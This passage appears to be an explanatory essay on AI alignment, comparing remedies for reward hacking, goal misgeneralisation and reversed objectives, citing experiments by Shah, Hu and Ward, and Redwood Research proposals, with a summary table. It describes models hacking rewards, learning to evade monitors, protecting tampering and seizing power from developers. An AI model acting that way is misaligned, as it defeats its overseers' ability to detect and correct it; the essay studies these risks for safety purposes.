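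More capability can hurt even when the reward is correct. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and no later learning could help. With a reversed objective, extra skill should make things worse from the start, unless it lets the system find a harmless way to tamper. That exception is unreliable, because a more skilled system would also be better at protecting its tampering.

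More varied training can correct a goal that has generalised badly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, and the agent learned to value shields. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had also experienced periods without monsters, and it did not make this mistake. The longer episodes helped because they included situations where the intended goal and the learned one required different actions.

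What training rewards matters as much as how varied the training is. In 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Scores improved on more than 80 per cent of over 50 benchmarks. If the reward had had the wrong sign, training on the same situations would presumably have spread the opposite traits just as widely.

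A more accurate account of what people value leaves fewer loopholes for a system to exploit and gives a reward-seeker a better grader to follow, but it can also make goal inversion more harmful. The robot with the bucket of mud did more damage with its owner's exact values reversed than with a cruder list reversed. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted early systems to avoid representing the worst outcomes at all.

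Blocking hacks is normally worthwhile, but penalising them can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confine what the model learns from a detected hack to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models, this prevented hacks, including some the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. But if the objective is reversed, a method that removed every hack would also remove the harmless one in the four-case example, leaving a system that competently does the opposite of its intended task.

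Other proposals, such as inoculation prompting, accept that some hacking will happen and try to make it less dangerous. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests shaping training so that, if hacking does generalise, it turns into a harmless kind of reward-seeking. Redwood's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* adds that developers could then give such a system the reward it seeks, so that it would have less to gain from taking power from them. Both Redwood proposals depend on the system having preferences that developers can easily satisfy. Developers can easily give a system a high score, but satisfying one with reversed values would mean bringing about the outcomes they are trying to prevent.

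In the table below, "inferred" marks an entry that rests on reasoning from the cases above and not on an experiment or proof.

| Remedy | Flawed proxy or reward-seeking | Reversed objective | Reversed learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Helps if training stops near the peak | Only limits the damage | Little use if the goal is already there (inferred) |
| Make the system more capable | Finds more loopholes, but may also understand the task better | More harm, unless it tampers harmlessly (inferred) | More harm (inferred) |
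| Make training more varied | Weakens narrow tricks, but theory predicts more reward-seeking | Spreads the reversal (inferred) | Helps if the reward is correct and the new situations expose the goal (inferred) |
| Describe human values more accurately | Fewer loopholes | More harm (inferred) | No direct effect (inferred) |
| Remove what the model learns from hacks | Worked in small models | May remove a harmless escape (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
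| Correct the grader | Corrects a reward-seeker while the grader has power over it | Removes the error, but the system may need retraining (inferred) | Not enough without retraining (inferred) |
| Satisfy the wish for reward cheaply | May reduce the incentive to seize power (proposed, untested) | Doesn't address the error (inferred) | Fails, because the goal is not cheap to satisfy (inferred) |

Most of the remedies in the table are safer once the developer knows that the objective has the right sign. The developer can check this by running answers through the whole program when the best one is already known. This takes very little effort, so it should come before trying to make the system more capable, widen its training or close its loopholes.
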